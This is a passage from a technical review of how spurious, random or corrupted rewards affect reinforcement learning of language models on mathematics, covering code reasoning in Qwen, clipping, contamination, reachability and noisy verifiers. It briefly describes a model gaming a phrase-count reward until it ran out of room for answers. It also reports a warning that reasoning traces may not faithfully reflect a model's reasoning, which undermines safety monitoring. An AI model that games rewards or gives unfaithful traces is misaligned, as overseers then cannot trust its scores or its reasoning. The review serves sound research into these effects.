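This is weaker evidence against the two methods than it may appear. Shao and colleagues did not tune the settings of test-time reinforcement learning for each new model. For the one-shot method, they left out a term in the original training objective that encourages varied outputs, and they used the same problem throughout, although the method's developers had noted that different models may need different problems. On Qwen2.5-7B, their one-shot run reached 54.8 per cent on MATH-500, while the model released by the method's developers scored 71.2 per cent. Some of the failures on Llama and OLMo could therefore come from the settings. Even so, results on Qwen alone don't establish that a training signal works on language models in general.

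### Code reasoning

To find out why Qwen2.5-Math-7B was so different, Shao and colleagues read its answers. When asked for the distance between the points (2, −6) and (−4, 3), the untrained model wrote a short Python program, then a line of "output", 10.816653826391969, and then the exact answer, 3√13. The model had no access to a Python interpreter, so it had generated the output as text like the rest of its answer, and the output was correct.

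Shao and colleagues call this behaviour *code reasoning*. It appeared in 65.0 per cent of the untrained model's answers to MATH-500. Answers with code were 60.9 per cent accurate and answers without it 28.0 per cent. (One table in the paper gives 35.0 for the second figure, but only 28.0 fits the overall accuracy of 49.4.) The smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B also did much better with code. Models outside the Qwen2.5-Math family either never wrote code or were worse when they did:

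| Model | Accuracy before training (%) | Answers with code (%) | Accuracy with code (%) | Accuracy without code (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.4 | 65.0 | 60.9 | 28.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 36.2 | 53.6 | 52.6 | 17.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 92.2 | 39.9 | 61.5 |
| OLMo2-7B-SFT | 21.4 | 98.0 | 21.0 | 40.0 |
| OLMo2-7B | 9.0 | 0 | none | 9.0 |
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 36.8 | 0 | none | 36.8 |

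During training on the four non-random rewards, the share of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's answers that contained code rose to around 90 per cent within 15 steps. Under random rewards it rose more slowly and eventually reached 95.6 per cent. With correct labels the share later fell, and by step 150 only 237 of 500 answers contained code, compared with 325 before training and 466 under the format reward. The model trained on correct labels had become better at solving problems in ordinary language, so the rewards had changed the policy in different ways despite similar MATH-500 scores.

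More frequent use of code cannot alone account for the whole gain. If 95.6 per cent of answers had used code, and answers in code and in language had each kept their original accuracy, the overall score would have been 59.5 per cent. That gain of about 10 points is less than half of what random rewards produced. Shao and colleagues also broke down the improvement by problem and found that, averaged over the rewards, 58.3 per cent came from problems on which the model switched from language to code, and 21.4 per cent from problems that it answered in language both before and after training.

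Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in most of its answers but did better without it, and 93.9 per cent of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped using code. The incorrect-label reward reduced its use of code, whereas it had increased code use in Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models shifted towards the method that worked better for them. This suggests that the incorrect labels carried some useful information, particularly as random rewards did not help Qwen2.5-7B.

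### Changing the amount of code directly

The link between code and accuracy might not have been causal, for instance if the model used code mainly on easier problems. Shao and colleagues therefore changed how often the models wrote code. First they forced every answer to begin with "Let's solve this using Python." Without any training, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B by 15.0 points and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by 24.2. It lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B by 19.4 points, Llama3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6, and the two OLMo models by between 1 and 3.

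Another experiment gave a reward of 1 to any answer that contained the word "python". After 20 steps, Qwen2.5-Math-7B used code in more than 99 per cent of its answers, and the Qwen2.5-Math models gained at least as much accuracy as they had from the forced opening. The other models improved little. So for the Qwen2.5-Math models, using more code does cause higher scores.

In the reverse test, Shao and colleagues combined each reward with a ban on code, so that an answer earned 1 only if it met the original condition and did not contain "python". With the ban, the format reward stopped helping Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Incorrect labels worked as well as before on MATH-500 and somewhat less well on AMC and AIME, and correct labels still produced gains. On OLMo2-7B-SFT, where reasoning in code hurt accuracy, the ban turned losses from the format and incorrect rewards into gains of 8.9 and 5.5 points.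 Code reasoning therefore explains much of the format reward's effect but less of the effect of incorrect labels.

Repetition is another habit that training can change easily. Qwen2.5-Math models tend to repeat themselves. Training them with a reward of 0 for answers in which any string occurred more than ten times, and 1 for all other answers, raised their scores. The same reward did not raise the scores of other models.

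The starting accuracy of 49.4 per cent depended partly on the prompt. Shao and colleagues had used Qwen's default prompt, which asks the model to reason step by step and put its answer in a box. Three other prompts, two of them from earlier research, gave between 55.8 and 63.2 per cent. A paragraph of "Lorem ipsum" placeholder text gave 68.8 per cent, a gain of 19.4 points. Random rewards had added 21.4 points under the default prompt, so changing the prompt achieved nearly all of that increase without updating the model. Not every meaningless prompt helped, and Shao and colleagues present this result as a sign of how sensitive the model is to its context.

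In June 2025, Shao and colleagues proposed that the training drew out abilities the model had gained in earlier training, and they left the exact mechanism to future work. Their February 2026 revision reports the same gains for random and correct rewards, but they now attribute the effect of random rewards to clipping, which they had previously offered as a conjecture. They also state that large gains on Qwen from random rewards need not be genuine improvements in capability. Gupta and Joshi list contamination and the strength of the starting model as rival explanations and consider the question open.

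### Random rewards on earlier versions of OLMo

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that random rewards improve some earlier versions of OLMo2-7B. The model would not be expected to benefit if random rewards could only strengthen an effective habit, such as Qwen's use of code. The study trained *checkpoints*, copies saved at different points in the model's original training, for 500 steps each with either correct or random rewards, and tested them on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

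| OLMo-2 checkpoint | Mean gain, correct rewards | Mean gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Early pre-training (34 billion tokens) | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pre-training (3,896 billion tokens) | 79.5 | 4.3 |

The first checkpoint in the table is another case of a valid reward that was not sufficient. After a further 5 billion tokens of *mid-training*, a stage that uses more selective and task-focused data, random rewards produced a mean gain of 26.8 points from a starting accuracy of 13.5 per cent. Four of the eight runs ended between 59.0 and 77.5 per cent. The mean implies that the other four averaged between about 8 and 17 per cent, close to where they began. An experimenter who ran only one seed could therefore have reported either a large effect or none.

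The effect also varied widely across the twelve mid-training checkpoints. The mean change under random rewards ranged from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeded 10 points at only three checkpoints. Shao and colleagues trained the finished OLMo2-7B and tested it on different problems, so their finding of little change may well be right, but it does not show that the same holds for every OLMo model.

Mao and colleagues also varied the model being trained separately from the source of its training outputs. They collected outputs from the last pre-training checkpoint, assigned them random rewards, and trained both that checkpoint and the first mid-training checkpoint on the same outputs and rewards. Over 16 paired runs, the earlier checkpoint gained 0.6 points on average and the later one gained 4.5. When the outputs came from the later checkpoint instead, the gains were 2.9 and 13.7 points, respectively.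 In both cases, the later checkpoint gained more from the same outputs and rewards.

In their oddest experiment, they replaced each problem with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem and show the reasoning. Under random rewards, the best of 32 runs raised a later mid-training checkpoint's accuracy on real problems from 20.5 to 68.5 per cent. When they removed the instruction as well, accuracy stayed between 14.5 and 23 per cent. The 68.5 per cent figure calls for caution because selecting the best run required an answer key, even though training used no valid measure of correctness.

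## Why scores can rise without correct feedback

If each reward is a coin flip, the plain form of GRPO does not push the policy in any particular direction on average. All outputs in a group have the same chance of being rewarded, so they have the same expected advantage. That expected advantage must be zero because the advantages in a group sum to zero. For example, the rewards 1, 0, 1, 0 give four outputs advantages of +1, −1, +1 and −1. The rewards 0, 1, 0, 1 are equally likely and reverse every sign, so the two updates cancel on average.

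Mao and colleagues state this as a theorem. Let *Sᵢ* be the direction in parameter space that makes output *i* more probable, *Aᵢ* its advantage, and *G* the number of outputs in the group. The estimated gradient is

*ĝ* = (1/*G*) Σ *AᵢSᵢ*

and its expected value is zero whenever the rewards are independent of the outputs. The coin need not be fair, so the result also covers the other reward probabilities that Shao and colleagues tried.

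By a second theorem, if the rewards, updates and stopping rule don't depend on the answer key, replacing the key with any other doesn't change the probability of any training run. The gains from random rewards therefore can't come from information in those rewards about which answers are correct.

### Random steps can still change a model

An average of zero does not keep the model still. Each update is a step in a random direction, and hundreds of steps can take the model a long way. Their spread is

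Cov(*ĝ*) = (*a*/*G*) *F*

For a fair coin, *a* = 1 − 2^(1−*G*), which is the probability that the rewards in a group are not all equal. *F*, the Fisher information, measures how much the directions *Sᵢ* vary across the policy's outputs. It depends on the model and the prompt, so both influence how the noise changes the model.

Random steps can also change the *average* behaviour. Suppose a single logit controls how often a model uses some method, and the rate starts at 10 per cent. A step of +1 in the logit raises the rate to 23.2 per cent and a step of −1 lowers it to 3.9 per cent, for an average of 13.6 per cent. Starting from 65 per cent, the same two steps give an average of 62.0 per cent. In this toy model, noise raises the average rate of rare habits and lowers that of common ones. Code reasoning was already common in Qwen2.5-Math-7B and became more so under random rewards, so this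 effect would have worked against the change.

Real training also differs from the plain algorithm. The usual optimiser, AdamW, rescales each gradient using earlier ones, so gradients that average zero can still produce steps that don't. In their random-reward runs, Mao and colleagues included a small extra term that lowers the probability of sampled tokens regardless of reward. Researchers have argued most about another difference, clipping.

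### Clipping

GRPO clips the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. With the common threshold of 0.2, it stops pushing up the probability of a token with a positive advantage once this ratio exceeds 1.2, and stops pushing down the probability of a token with a negative advantage once the ratio falls below 0.8. Every ratio is 1 immediately after sampling, so clipping has no effect at first. Shao and colleagues used each batch of outputs for eight updates, so clipping could affect the later updates.

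The two limits affect likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with an old probability of 0.9 hits the lower limit at 0.72, but its upper limit would be 1.08, which is impossible to reach, so clipping can restrict only its decreases. A token at 0.02 hits the upper limit at 0.024, after a gain of only 0.004, and this limit is slightly closer than the lower one in proportional terms. When upward and downward pushes are equally common, as they are with random rewards, the result is a small net push towards tokens that were already likely.

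In the revised version of their paper, Shao and colleagues argue that this bias raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score by strengthening its existing preference for code reasoning. The same bias would do little for a model whose usual method was no better than its alternatives. This explanation fits the pattern across model families. It also explains how training could push the model in a consistent direction even though the rewards were random.

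*Exploration vs Exploitation* disputes the explanation with a calculation and an experiment. The calculation compares the typical size of the unclipped training signal with that of the correction clipping makes to it. For settings like those used on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, where clipping affected about 0.1 per cent of tokens, the unclipped signal is at least 17 times larger than the correction.

That ratio is weaker evidence than it looks. Under random rewards the unclipped signal points in a different direction at each update and averages out, while a bias accumulates. Noise grows with the square root of the number of steps and a constant bias grows with the number itself, so a bias one seventeenth the size of the noise would catch up after about 300 steps. (The correction could be smaller than the bound allows, and it need not always point the same way.)

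The experiment is harder to dismiss. Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on random rewards several times with clipping and several times without. Accuracy on MATH-500 often improved without clipping and could decline with it, roughly the opposite of what the clipping account predicts. Policy entropy rose without clipping and fell with it, so accuracy could improve while the model became less certain. A version of Llama-8B distilled from the reasoning model R1 went from 65.6 to 76.6 per cent within 100 steps without clipping, but its gradients exploded at around step 150.

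These results conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, who found consistent gains with the standard clipped algorithm. But according to Mao and colleagues, Shao's team also reported occasional high-scoring runs without clipping. Mao and colleagues made only one update per group of outputs, so clipping could rarely take effect. In their newer experiments, 0.24 per cent of training steps contained any token outside the limits. In an earlier set of 55 runs, no step did, yet some runs still gained. Clipping is therefore not necessary for a gain, but it may have contributed to the original result, because Shao and colleagues reused each batch, which gave clipping more chances to take effect.

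### Contamination

A model may have memorized the answer to a test question from earlier training data but still fail to produce it reliably. Further training could raise its score by making it recall the answer more often, without making it better at mathematics.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* tests whether Qwen2.5 had memorised benchmark questions by showing it only the first part of a question and checking whether it could supply the rest and the answer. The paper reports evidence of contamination on MATH-500. It then introduces a generator of new arithmetic problems, which the model could not have memorised. On these problems, correct rewards produced sustained gains, while random and incorrect rewards did not.

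Yan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, looked for signs of recall inside the model. They first measured *perplexity*, which is low when a model assigns high probability to a text. As Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect labels, the perplexity of the correct MATH-500 answers fell, but that of the full text, including the question, rose. In Llama and OLMo, both measures rose. On LiveMathBench, a newer benchmark used as an uncontaminated control, Qwen's perplexity remained high.

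Next they copied internal activations from the trained model into the untrained one, layer by layer, to find where the new answers came from. The results pointed to layers 18 to 20. When they restored the original weights in part of those layers, accuracy on a set of "leaked" MATH-500 questions fell from 98 to 86 per cent. Accuracy on the LiveMathBench questions they tested stayed at 70 per cent.

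The definition of "leaked" weakens this evidence. Yan and colleagues applied the word to questions that the model got wrong before training and right afterwards, which would also include questions it had learned to solve. The untrained model scored 78 per cent on the MATH-500 set used in the layer experiment, so the label is hardly a stable property of a question.

Yan and colleagues later tested roughly how much of the improvement recall might explain. They trained a detector to flag prompts that seemed to trigger memorised answers, and for those prompts they halved the activity of 50 selected neurons in layer 19. Of 128 MATH-500 questions that had changed from wrong to right, the detector flagged 79, and the intervention made 19 wrong again. The other 109, or 85 per cent, stayed right. Contamination could account for more than 15 per cent of the improvement, because recall could take other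 routes through the network, but most of the improvement remains unexplained by this test. The detector flagged none of the 30 AIME 2025 questions and none of the 100 from LiveMathBench.

Yan and colleagues attribute only some of the gains to memorization. Qwen also improved slightly on LiveMathBench, and correct, incorrect and random rewards produced gains on largely the same questions. They suggest that training may have improved the format of the answers or drawn out an ability the model already had.

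*Exploration vs Exploitation* argues that contamination can't be the full explanation, because the distilled Llama model gained from random rewards while the smaller, possibly contaminated Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not gain comparably. The second result shows only that contamination is not enough. The first is not a clean counterexample, since the paper reports contamination in both the model from which the distilled Llama started and the one that taught it. (Yan and colleagues found no such effect in Llama-3.1-8B.)

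The better counterexample comes from the OLMo2-7B checkpoints, where random rewards sometimes produced large gains on newly generated word problems. The model could not have recalled the answers to those problems, but it had seen similar ones, because its mid-training data included material in the style of GSM8K, a well-known set of school arithmetic problems. Mao and colleagues distinguish remembering an answer from applying a familiar procedure to a new problem, and count the second as an ability. Contamination is still a plausible cause of part of Qwen's gain on MATH-500, but random rewards can raise scores without contamination.

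### Model strength

*Exploration vs Exploitation* proposes instead that random rewards do less harm to strong models. Suppose *n* of the *G* outputs in a group are correct. A correct key would give those outputs a total reward of *n*(*G* − *n*)/*G* above the group average. Random rewards give them a total of zero on average, though the total varies from group to group. The paper calls the shortfall "damage". Its expected value is

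*n*(*G* − *n*)/*G*

and its variance is a quarter of that. For a group of 16 outputs:

| Correct outputs | Expected damage | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| 4 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 8 | 4.00 | 1.00 |
| 12 | 3.00 | 0.87 |
| 15 | 0.94 | 0.48 |

The standard deviation falls in the lower half of the table, which may explain why accuracy curves fluctuate less for models that start at around 70 per cent than for those that start at around 50. The formula is symmetrical, so the damage is as small for a model that is nearly always wrong as for one that is nearly always right, and it falls as models get stronger only when more than half the outputs are correct.

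Random rewards contribute nothing on average, so the expected damage from using them is the whole signal that a correct answer key would have provided. A strong model loses less because it had less left to learn from the key. This could explain why random rewards don't ruin a strong model, but it doesn't explain why the model does better than it would with no training.

The experiments give the idea some support. When Qwen2.5-Math-7B was trained on past AIME problems, which are harder than the original set, its accuracy fluctuated for 20 epochs with little improvement. Two stronger models, QwQ-32B and the distilled Llama, made early gains on the same data. The three models also differ in their earlier training, so strength may not explain the different results.

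The OLMo2-7B data fit less well. Mao and colleagues report scores for twelve mid-training checkpoints, and the largest mean gains under random rewards, 26.8 and 20.4 points, came at the two checkpoints with the lowest starting accuracies, 13.5 and 11.5 per cent. Two checkpoints only 5 billion training tokens apart started at 26.0 and 23.5 per cent, but their scores changed by an average of +13.3 and −8.8 points. These means are uncertain because each checkpoint had eight runs, but starting accuracy is clearly a poor guide to which checkpoint will benefit.

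### Reachability

An experiment by Mao and colleagues bears directly on the model-strength account. They trained two checkpoints on the same outputs with the same random rewards. In each comparison, the same wrong answers earned a reward by chance, so the number of misplaced rewards can't explain why the later checkpoint gained more.

The best runs make the difference look far larger than the averages do:

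| Source of the outputs | Checkpoint trained | Starting accuracy (%) | Mean gain over 16 runs (points) | Best final accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 0.6 | 9.5 |
| End of pre-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 4.5 | 80.0 |
| Early mid-training | End of pre-training | 2.5 | 2.9 | 14.0 |
| Early mid-training | Early mid-training | 13.5 | 13.7 | 57.0 |

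One run accounts for almost all of the gain in the second row. It rose from 13.5 to 80.0 per cent, a gain of 66.5 points. The mean gain of 4.5 points over 16 runs totals about 72 points, so the other 15 runs together gained only 5 or 6, or less than half a point each. The result in the last row depends less on a single run, since excluding its best run still leaves a mean gain of nearly 12 points.

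Mao and colleagues call the property that separates the two checkpoints *reachability*. For a starting model θ₀ and a training budget *B*, it is

Reach(θ₀) = the highest expected performance that any allowed training procedure can achieve within *B*

The designer has to specify what the allowed procedures may use, such as the prompts, the rewards and the rule for stopping. If no procedure may use the answer key, random-reward training is still one of the allowed procedures, so its average result is a lower bound on reachability.

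Researchers describe three stages in the development of OLMo2-7B. A *dormant* checkpoint improves little under either correct or random rewards. A *receptive* one learns from correct rewards but gains little from random ones. An *autodidactic* one can improve under both. A checkpoint's response to training can change before its score does. The model scored 3.5 per cent on arithmetic problems after both 462 billion and 839 billion training tokens, but training with correct rewards raised the earlier checkpoint to an average of 5.3 per cent and the later one to 31.1 per cent.

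The stages vary by task and model. With correct rewards, the 462-billion-token checkpoint that barely learned arithmetic reached 97.5 per cent on a task that required looking up invented facts in the prompt. In programming, gains from correct and random rewards first appeared together, so there was no separate receptive stage. SmolLM2-1.7B, a smaller open model, became receptive at the last of the four checkpoints tested but never gained much from random rewards. The newer OLMo-3-7B responded strongly to random rewards only late in mid-training.

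"Autodidactic" also suggests more reliability than the results show. Of 96 arithmetic runs with random rewards on mid-training checkpoints, 35 reached at least 50 per cent accuracy at one of the scheduled tests, but only 15 were still there at the end. (All 15 fell below 50 per cent under a stricter rule for answer format.)

Reachability is an incomplete explanation. Saying that a model improved because it could reach a better policy comes close to restating the result. The definition is useful as a measurement, and the shared-output experiment shows that something about the learner matters beyond the outputs it produces. Mao and colleagues leave the mechanism open and allow that training may just make the model more reliable at choosing among answers it could already give.

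### Prompts and the spread of results

Their experiments with altered prompts say more about the mechanism. Using the last mid-training checkpoint, which started at 20.5 per cent, they varied the text of the training prompts and tested every model on the same real arithmetic problems:

| Training prompts | Runs | Mean final accuracy (%) | Best (%) | Runs that gained over 10 points | Runs that ended at 5% or below |
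|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real arithmetic problems | 32 | 14.0 | 78.0 | 3 | 15 |
| The same problems with the words shuffled | 16 | 15.6 | 55.5 | 2 | 6 |
| Unrelated exam questions | 16 | 23.3 | 86.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Random tokens with the maths instruction | 32 | 17.5 | 68.5 | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 20.4 | 23.0 | 0 | 0 |

The first four kinds of prompt all included the mathematics instruction. Only the unrelated exam questions raised the average score, and by less than 3 points. Real problems lowered it the most. The instruction reliably widened the spread of scores, with a few large gains and many collapses. Without the instruction, scores barely moved, although training still changed the model's adjustable weights.

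We would expect this from the covariance formula. The prompt determines which outputs the model writes and therefore which parameters the random updates disturb. If the prompt makes the model attempt mathematics, the noise affects its mathematics, for better or worse. If the prompt is meaningless text without an instruction, the noise affects other behavior instead. Mao and colleagues describe the model as drawing on task information in the prompt, which is compatible with this explanation. But the average results on this checkpoint give no reason to think that the noise tended to help.

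Mao and colleagues also cite a study by Clay and colleagues, in which Qwen2.5-Math improved when trained with random rewards on mathematics prompts. With ordinary chat prompts, its MATH score hardly changed and its AMC score fell.

### Choosing the best run

When trained models vary in their results, picking the best one can produce a gain. With random tokens and the instruction, the average model got worse, but the best of the 32 improved greatly. Training would have produced the same 32 models with any answer key. Correct answers matter when the experimenter uses them to choose the best model, and a different key might have led to a different choice.

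Mao and colleagues limit how much information selection can add. Choosing one of *N* models conveys at most log₂ *N* bits, or 3 bits for 8 runs and 5 bits for 32. This does not limit the gain in accuracy, because a single bit is enough to choose between an excellent model and a useless one. Training followed by selection amounts to a search that generates candidate models with coin flips and uses the answer key to choose among them.

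The answer key can also influence the result before the main experiments begin. Mao and colleagues first tried 34 configurations in 1,224 exploratory runs and used the results to set the learning rate and another setting. They acknowledge that their theorem does not undo this earlier tuning. The rewards within each later run still carried no information about correctness, but the average gain came from a procedure chosen partly using labelled tests.

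### Rewards for wrong answers

The zero-gradient theorem does not cover the incorrect-label reward, because that reward depends on the output's answer. Correct outputs always receive 0 and some incorrect ones receive 1, so *J*, the average reward for correct outputs minus the average for incorrect ones, is negative. *Rate or Fate?* predicts stagnation or decline in this case, but Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved.

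The theory assumes that a verifier's errors depend only on whether an output is correct, and it tracks success on the training problems. Shao and colleagues tested on separate problems. Outputs that matched an incorrect label may often have contained good methods, which could still help on those test problems.

The choice of problems also limited the harm, because the model produced few correct outputs for training to discourage. Suppose nine outputs in a group of 16 match the wrong label, six give other wrong answers, and one is correct. The nine receive an advantage of +0.88 each, and the other seven receive −1.13 each. Only one seventh of the total penalty falls on the correct output, and the rest falls on the six other wrong answers.

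Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced the correct answers to a chosen share of the training problems with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept their gains in mathematics and science with up to 70 per cent of the labels corrupted. Llama's performance on held-out tests deteriorated once the share reached 50 per cent, as did Qwen's on problems about graphs (networks of points and links), which are rare in pre-training data. In mathematics, Llama earned almost the same training reward at every level of corruption, so it was fitting the wrong labels about as easily as the right ones. Because the same kind of corruption affected the two models differently, the labels alone cannot explain the results.

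Accuracy on the mislabelled training problems is worth measuring alongside test accuracy. If accuracy on those problems fell while test accuracy rose, the prediction of collapse would hold where the theory applies, and the improvement would have come from whatever carried over to other problems.

### What the model brings to training

Several of these disputes depend on what a model has learned before reinforcement learning begins. According to Yan and colleagues' summary, *Mirage or Method?* (2026) warns that the match between a model and a task can mislead researchers about how well reinforcement learning works. Rahman and colleagues studied what makes a model ready to learn from weak signals. They tested training with corrupted labels, with as few as eight problems, and with rewards based on the model's own majority vote or confidence.

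They found that models which improved on new problems tended to earn more reward gradually, while the others reached their maximum reward early. They defined saturation as the first step at which the average training reward comes within 1 per cent of its highest value. When trained on eight mathematics problems with correct labels, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B saturated at step 302 and gained 29.7 points on MATH-500, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct saturated at step 55 and gained 10.8 points. The relationship is loose, since the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B saturated at step 170, earlier than Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, but gained slightly more, at 32.1 points.

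Llama's outputs were more diverse than Qwen's, so a lack of variety was not its problem. But more of its correct answers followed reasoning that did not support them, according to a language-model judge. Rahman and colleagues use *faithfulness* to mean that the reasoning supports the answer, and they take its absence as a sign that the model is memorising answers.

Researchers tested whether earlier training was responsible by preparing several versions of Llama-3.2-3B, some of which were trained on a further 52 billion tokens of mathematical text. They then trained each model on either full reasoning traces or final solutions to the same 43,500 problems. Finally, they ran reinforcement learning in three settings: with eight problems, with majority-vote rewards, and with 70 per cent of the labels corrupted. Combining mathematical text with reasoning traces worked best in all three. Without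 the extra mathematical text, reasoning traces gave modest gains in the first two settings and none with corrupted labels.

This is causal evidence that earlier training determines which signals are sufficient. Whether faithfulness is the reason is less clear, because two other differences might matter. The reasoning traces contained about 1 billion tokens and the solutions only 0.27 billion, and the traces also taught the model to write at greater length.

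The self-generated rewards test whether these gains come merely from making a model more certain of the answers it is already likely to give. Directly rewarding confidence led to collapse in every setting under prolonged training. Majority voting helped only the mathematically specialised Qwen models, and one other model improved for a while before converging on a single output. Greater certainty may help for a time when a model's likely answers are good, but it does not reliably improve the model.

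### Which explanations can hold together

Most of the rival accounts explain different things, so more than one can be true. Random updates and clipping may explain why the policy changes at all. Those changes could then bring out memorised answers or code reasoning that the model acquired in earlier training. Clipping could, for instance, have pushed Qwen towards its most likely answers, some of which it had memorised. The evidence rules out only the claims that clipping or memorisation explains every gain, because gains can occur without clipping and on problems whose answers the model can't have seen. The claim that stronger models benefit more is the weakest, because it doesn't explain how they improve and the OLMo2-7B checkpoints don't fit it.

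An experimenter could separate the remaining causes by deliberately contaminating a model. The experimenter would give two copies of one open model extra training on mathematics problems of the same kind and difficulty, but include the questions and answers of a future test in only one copy's data. Both copies would then train on random rewards, with and without clipping, reusing each batch several times so that clipping can take effect. The experimenter would run each of the four combinations dozens of times and average its results.

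If recall is the cause, the copy with the planted answers should gain more on that test and lose its advantage on new problems. If clipping is the cause, both copies should gain on average when clipping is on, but not when it is off. If the gains come from random movement that happened to raise the score, scores should vary widely between runs in all four combinations, while the averages stay close to the starting score.

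## Experiments that corrupt a correct signal by a known amount

A coin-flip reward has no validity. An experimenter can study smaller losses of validity by adding errors of a chosen kind to a correct signal, at a chosen rate, and comparing the result with an otherwise identical run on the clean signal. Both trained models can be tested against the correct signal, so the comparison measures how much of a gain depends on validity.

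### Wrong labels and flawed demonstrations

Researchers used this design on image classifiers long before RLVR. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained neural networks on image collections in which wrong labels far outnumbered correct ones. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, accuracy stayed above 90 per cent even with 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one.

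If there are 100 random labels for each correct one, and each random label is equally likely to be any of the ten digits, about 10 of the 100 are right by chance. The correct digit then gets about 11 of the 101 labels and each wrong digit gets about 10. The correct digit is still the most common label, so a network trained on enough examples can learn it. Rolnick and colleagues needed larger datasets as the noise increased, which they attribute to a smaller effective batch size, as if each update used fewer examples.

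Language models can also learn by imitating *reasoning traces*, which are solutions that show the intermediate steps. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, altered long traces that included reflection and backtracking. Training on incorrect samples or removing typical reasoning keywords had little effect on performance. Performance depended critically on the structure of the traces and very little on the content of individual steps.

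*Beyond Semantics* (2025) makes the stronger claim that, although traces seem to improve a model's answers, a developer who only wants better answers doesn't need to make the steps meaningful. A trace could then be sufficient for training without being a valid account of how the model reaches its answer. The paper warns against relying on such traces for safety monitoring, which depends on their validity.

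Neither result is much evidence about the effect of wrong answers in RLVR. A model that imitates a trace learns from every token, so a wrong final answer corrupts only a small part of the signal, but in RLVR the final answer usually determines the whole reward.

### Randomly flipped rewards

The simplest error to add to a verifier is a *random* one, whose probability depends only on whether the output is correct, so the policy can't learn to cause or avoid it. In theory, learning under such errors depends on *J*, the share of correct outputs that the verifier accepts minus the share of incorrect outputs that it accepts.

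*Rate or Fate?* tested this by training Qwen2.5-3B on Python programming tasks for two epochs at different values of *J*. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when *J* was positive and fell when it was negative, with the boundary near zero.

The theory also predicts that noise changes only the speed of learning, but these runs were too short to confirm that. At *J* = 0.3, Gupta and Joshi report final scores of 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 for clean training. The theory allows for long delays. Once most outputs are correct, the remaining error rate shrinks in proportion to 1/*t*², where *t* is training time, if the verifier never rejects a correct output, but only in proportion to 1/*t* if it sometimes does. Cutting the error rate tenfold therefore takes about ten times as long with a verifier that sometimes rejects correct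 outputs, compared with about three times as long with one that never does. If training also includes a penalty for drifting from a reference model, the policy settles at a level that depends on *J*, so more training may not close the gap.

In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with PPO, an algorithm that compares rewards with the predictions of a second model instead of a group average. They selected questions at random and flipped the rewards for all four outputs to each one. With 40 per cent of questions flipped, *J* is only 0.2, yet accuracy on MATH-500 peaked at 72.02 per cent, compared with 75.85 per cent for clean training. With 50 per cent flipped, *J* is 0, and training failed.

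The model started at about 5 per cent, but Shao and colleagues measured 41.6 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B before training, under a different prompt. Much of the rise during noisy training may therefore come from learning to give answers in the required form.

Another explanation, from Lv and colleagues, is that outputs with wrong answers often contain sound reasoning worth rewarding. To test it, they stopped checking answers and gave a reward of 0.025 for each appearance of one of 40 phrases such as "First I need to", up to a total of 1. Accuracy peaked at 70.21 per cent, then fell because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space for a final answer.

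The phrase reward was sufficient for most of the gain, at least for a while, even though it is not a valid measure of correctness. But it did draw on the answer key indirectly, because the researchers chose the phrases from the outputs of a model they had trained with correct rewards.

The same team also varied the accuracy of reward models for open-ended questions. A policy trained with an 85 per cent accurate reward model had a net win rate of only 4 per cent over one trained with a 75 per cent accurate model, but it did much better than one trained with a 65 per cent accurate model.

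How many flips training can tolerate also depends on the model. According to Gupta and Joshi, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed in Lv's experiments when 30 per cent of questions were flipped. *J* is 0.4 at that rate, twice its value in the 40 per cent run where Qwen did not collapse, and the theory predicts slower learning at worst.

### Flipping one output or the whole group

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, kept the error rate fixed and changed which verdicts went wrong together. They trained models with GRPO on short Python problems, each with three unit tests, and rewarded an output for the share of tests it passed. They then flipped 10 per cent of the results in four ways. The table gives the average reward on 90 validation problems, scored by correct tests:

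| What each random flip reversed | Qwen3 8B, best | Qwen3 8B, final | GLM4 9B, best | GLM4 9B, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (clean run) | 0.900 | 0.884 | 0.905 | 0.884 |
| Every result for the whole group | 0.891 | 0.883 | 0.900 | 0.895 |
| One test, for the whole group | 0.893 | 0.881 | 0.891 | 0.869 |
| One output, on all its tests | 0.864 | 0.863 | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| A single result | 0.854 | 0.852 | 0.875 | 0.864 |

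Errors that hit the whole group did less damage than errors that hit outputs separately. Several of these settings had only one or two runs, so the size of the difference is uncertain, but GRPO's arithmetic gives a reason to expect it. Flipping every reward in a group changes *r* to 1 − *r*, which reverses every advantage exactly. With a flip probability of *p*,

average advantage = (1 − *p*)*A* − *pA* = (1 − 2*p*)*A*

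where *A* is the correct advantage. At 10 per cent, the average update keeps 80 per cent of its strength on every problem, easy or hard (before clipping).

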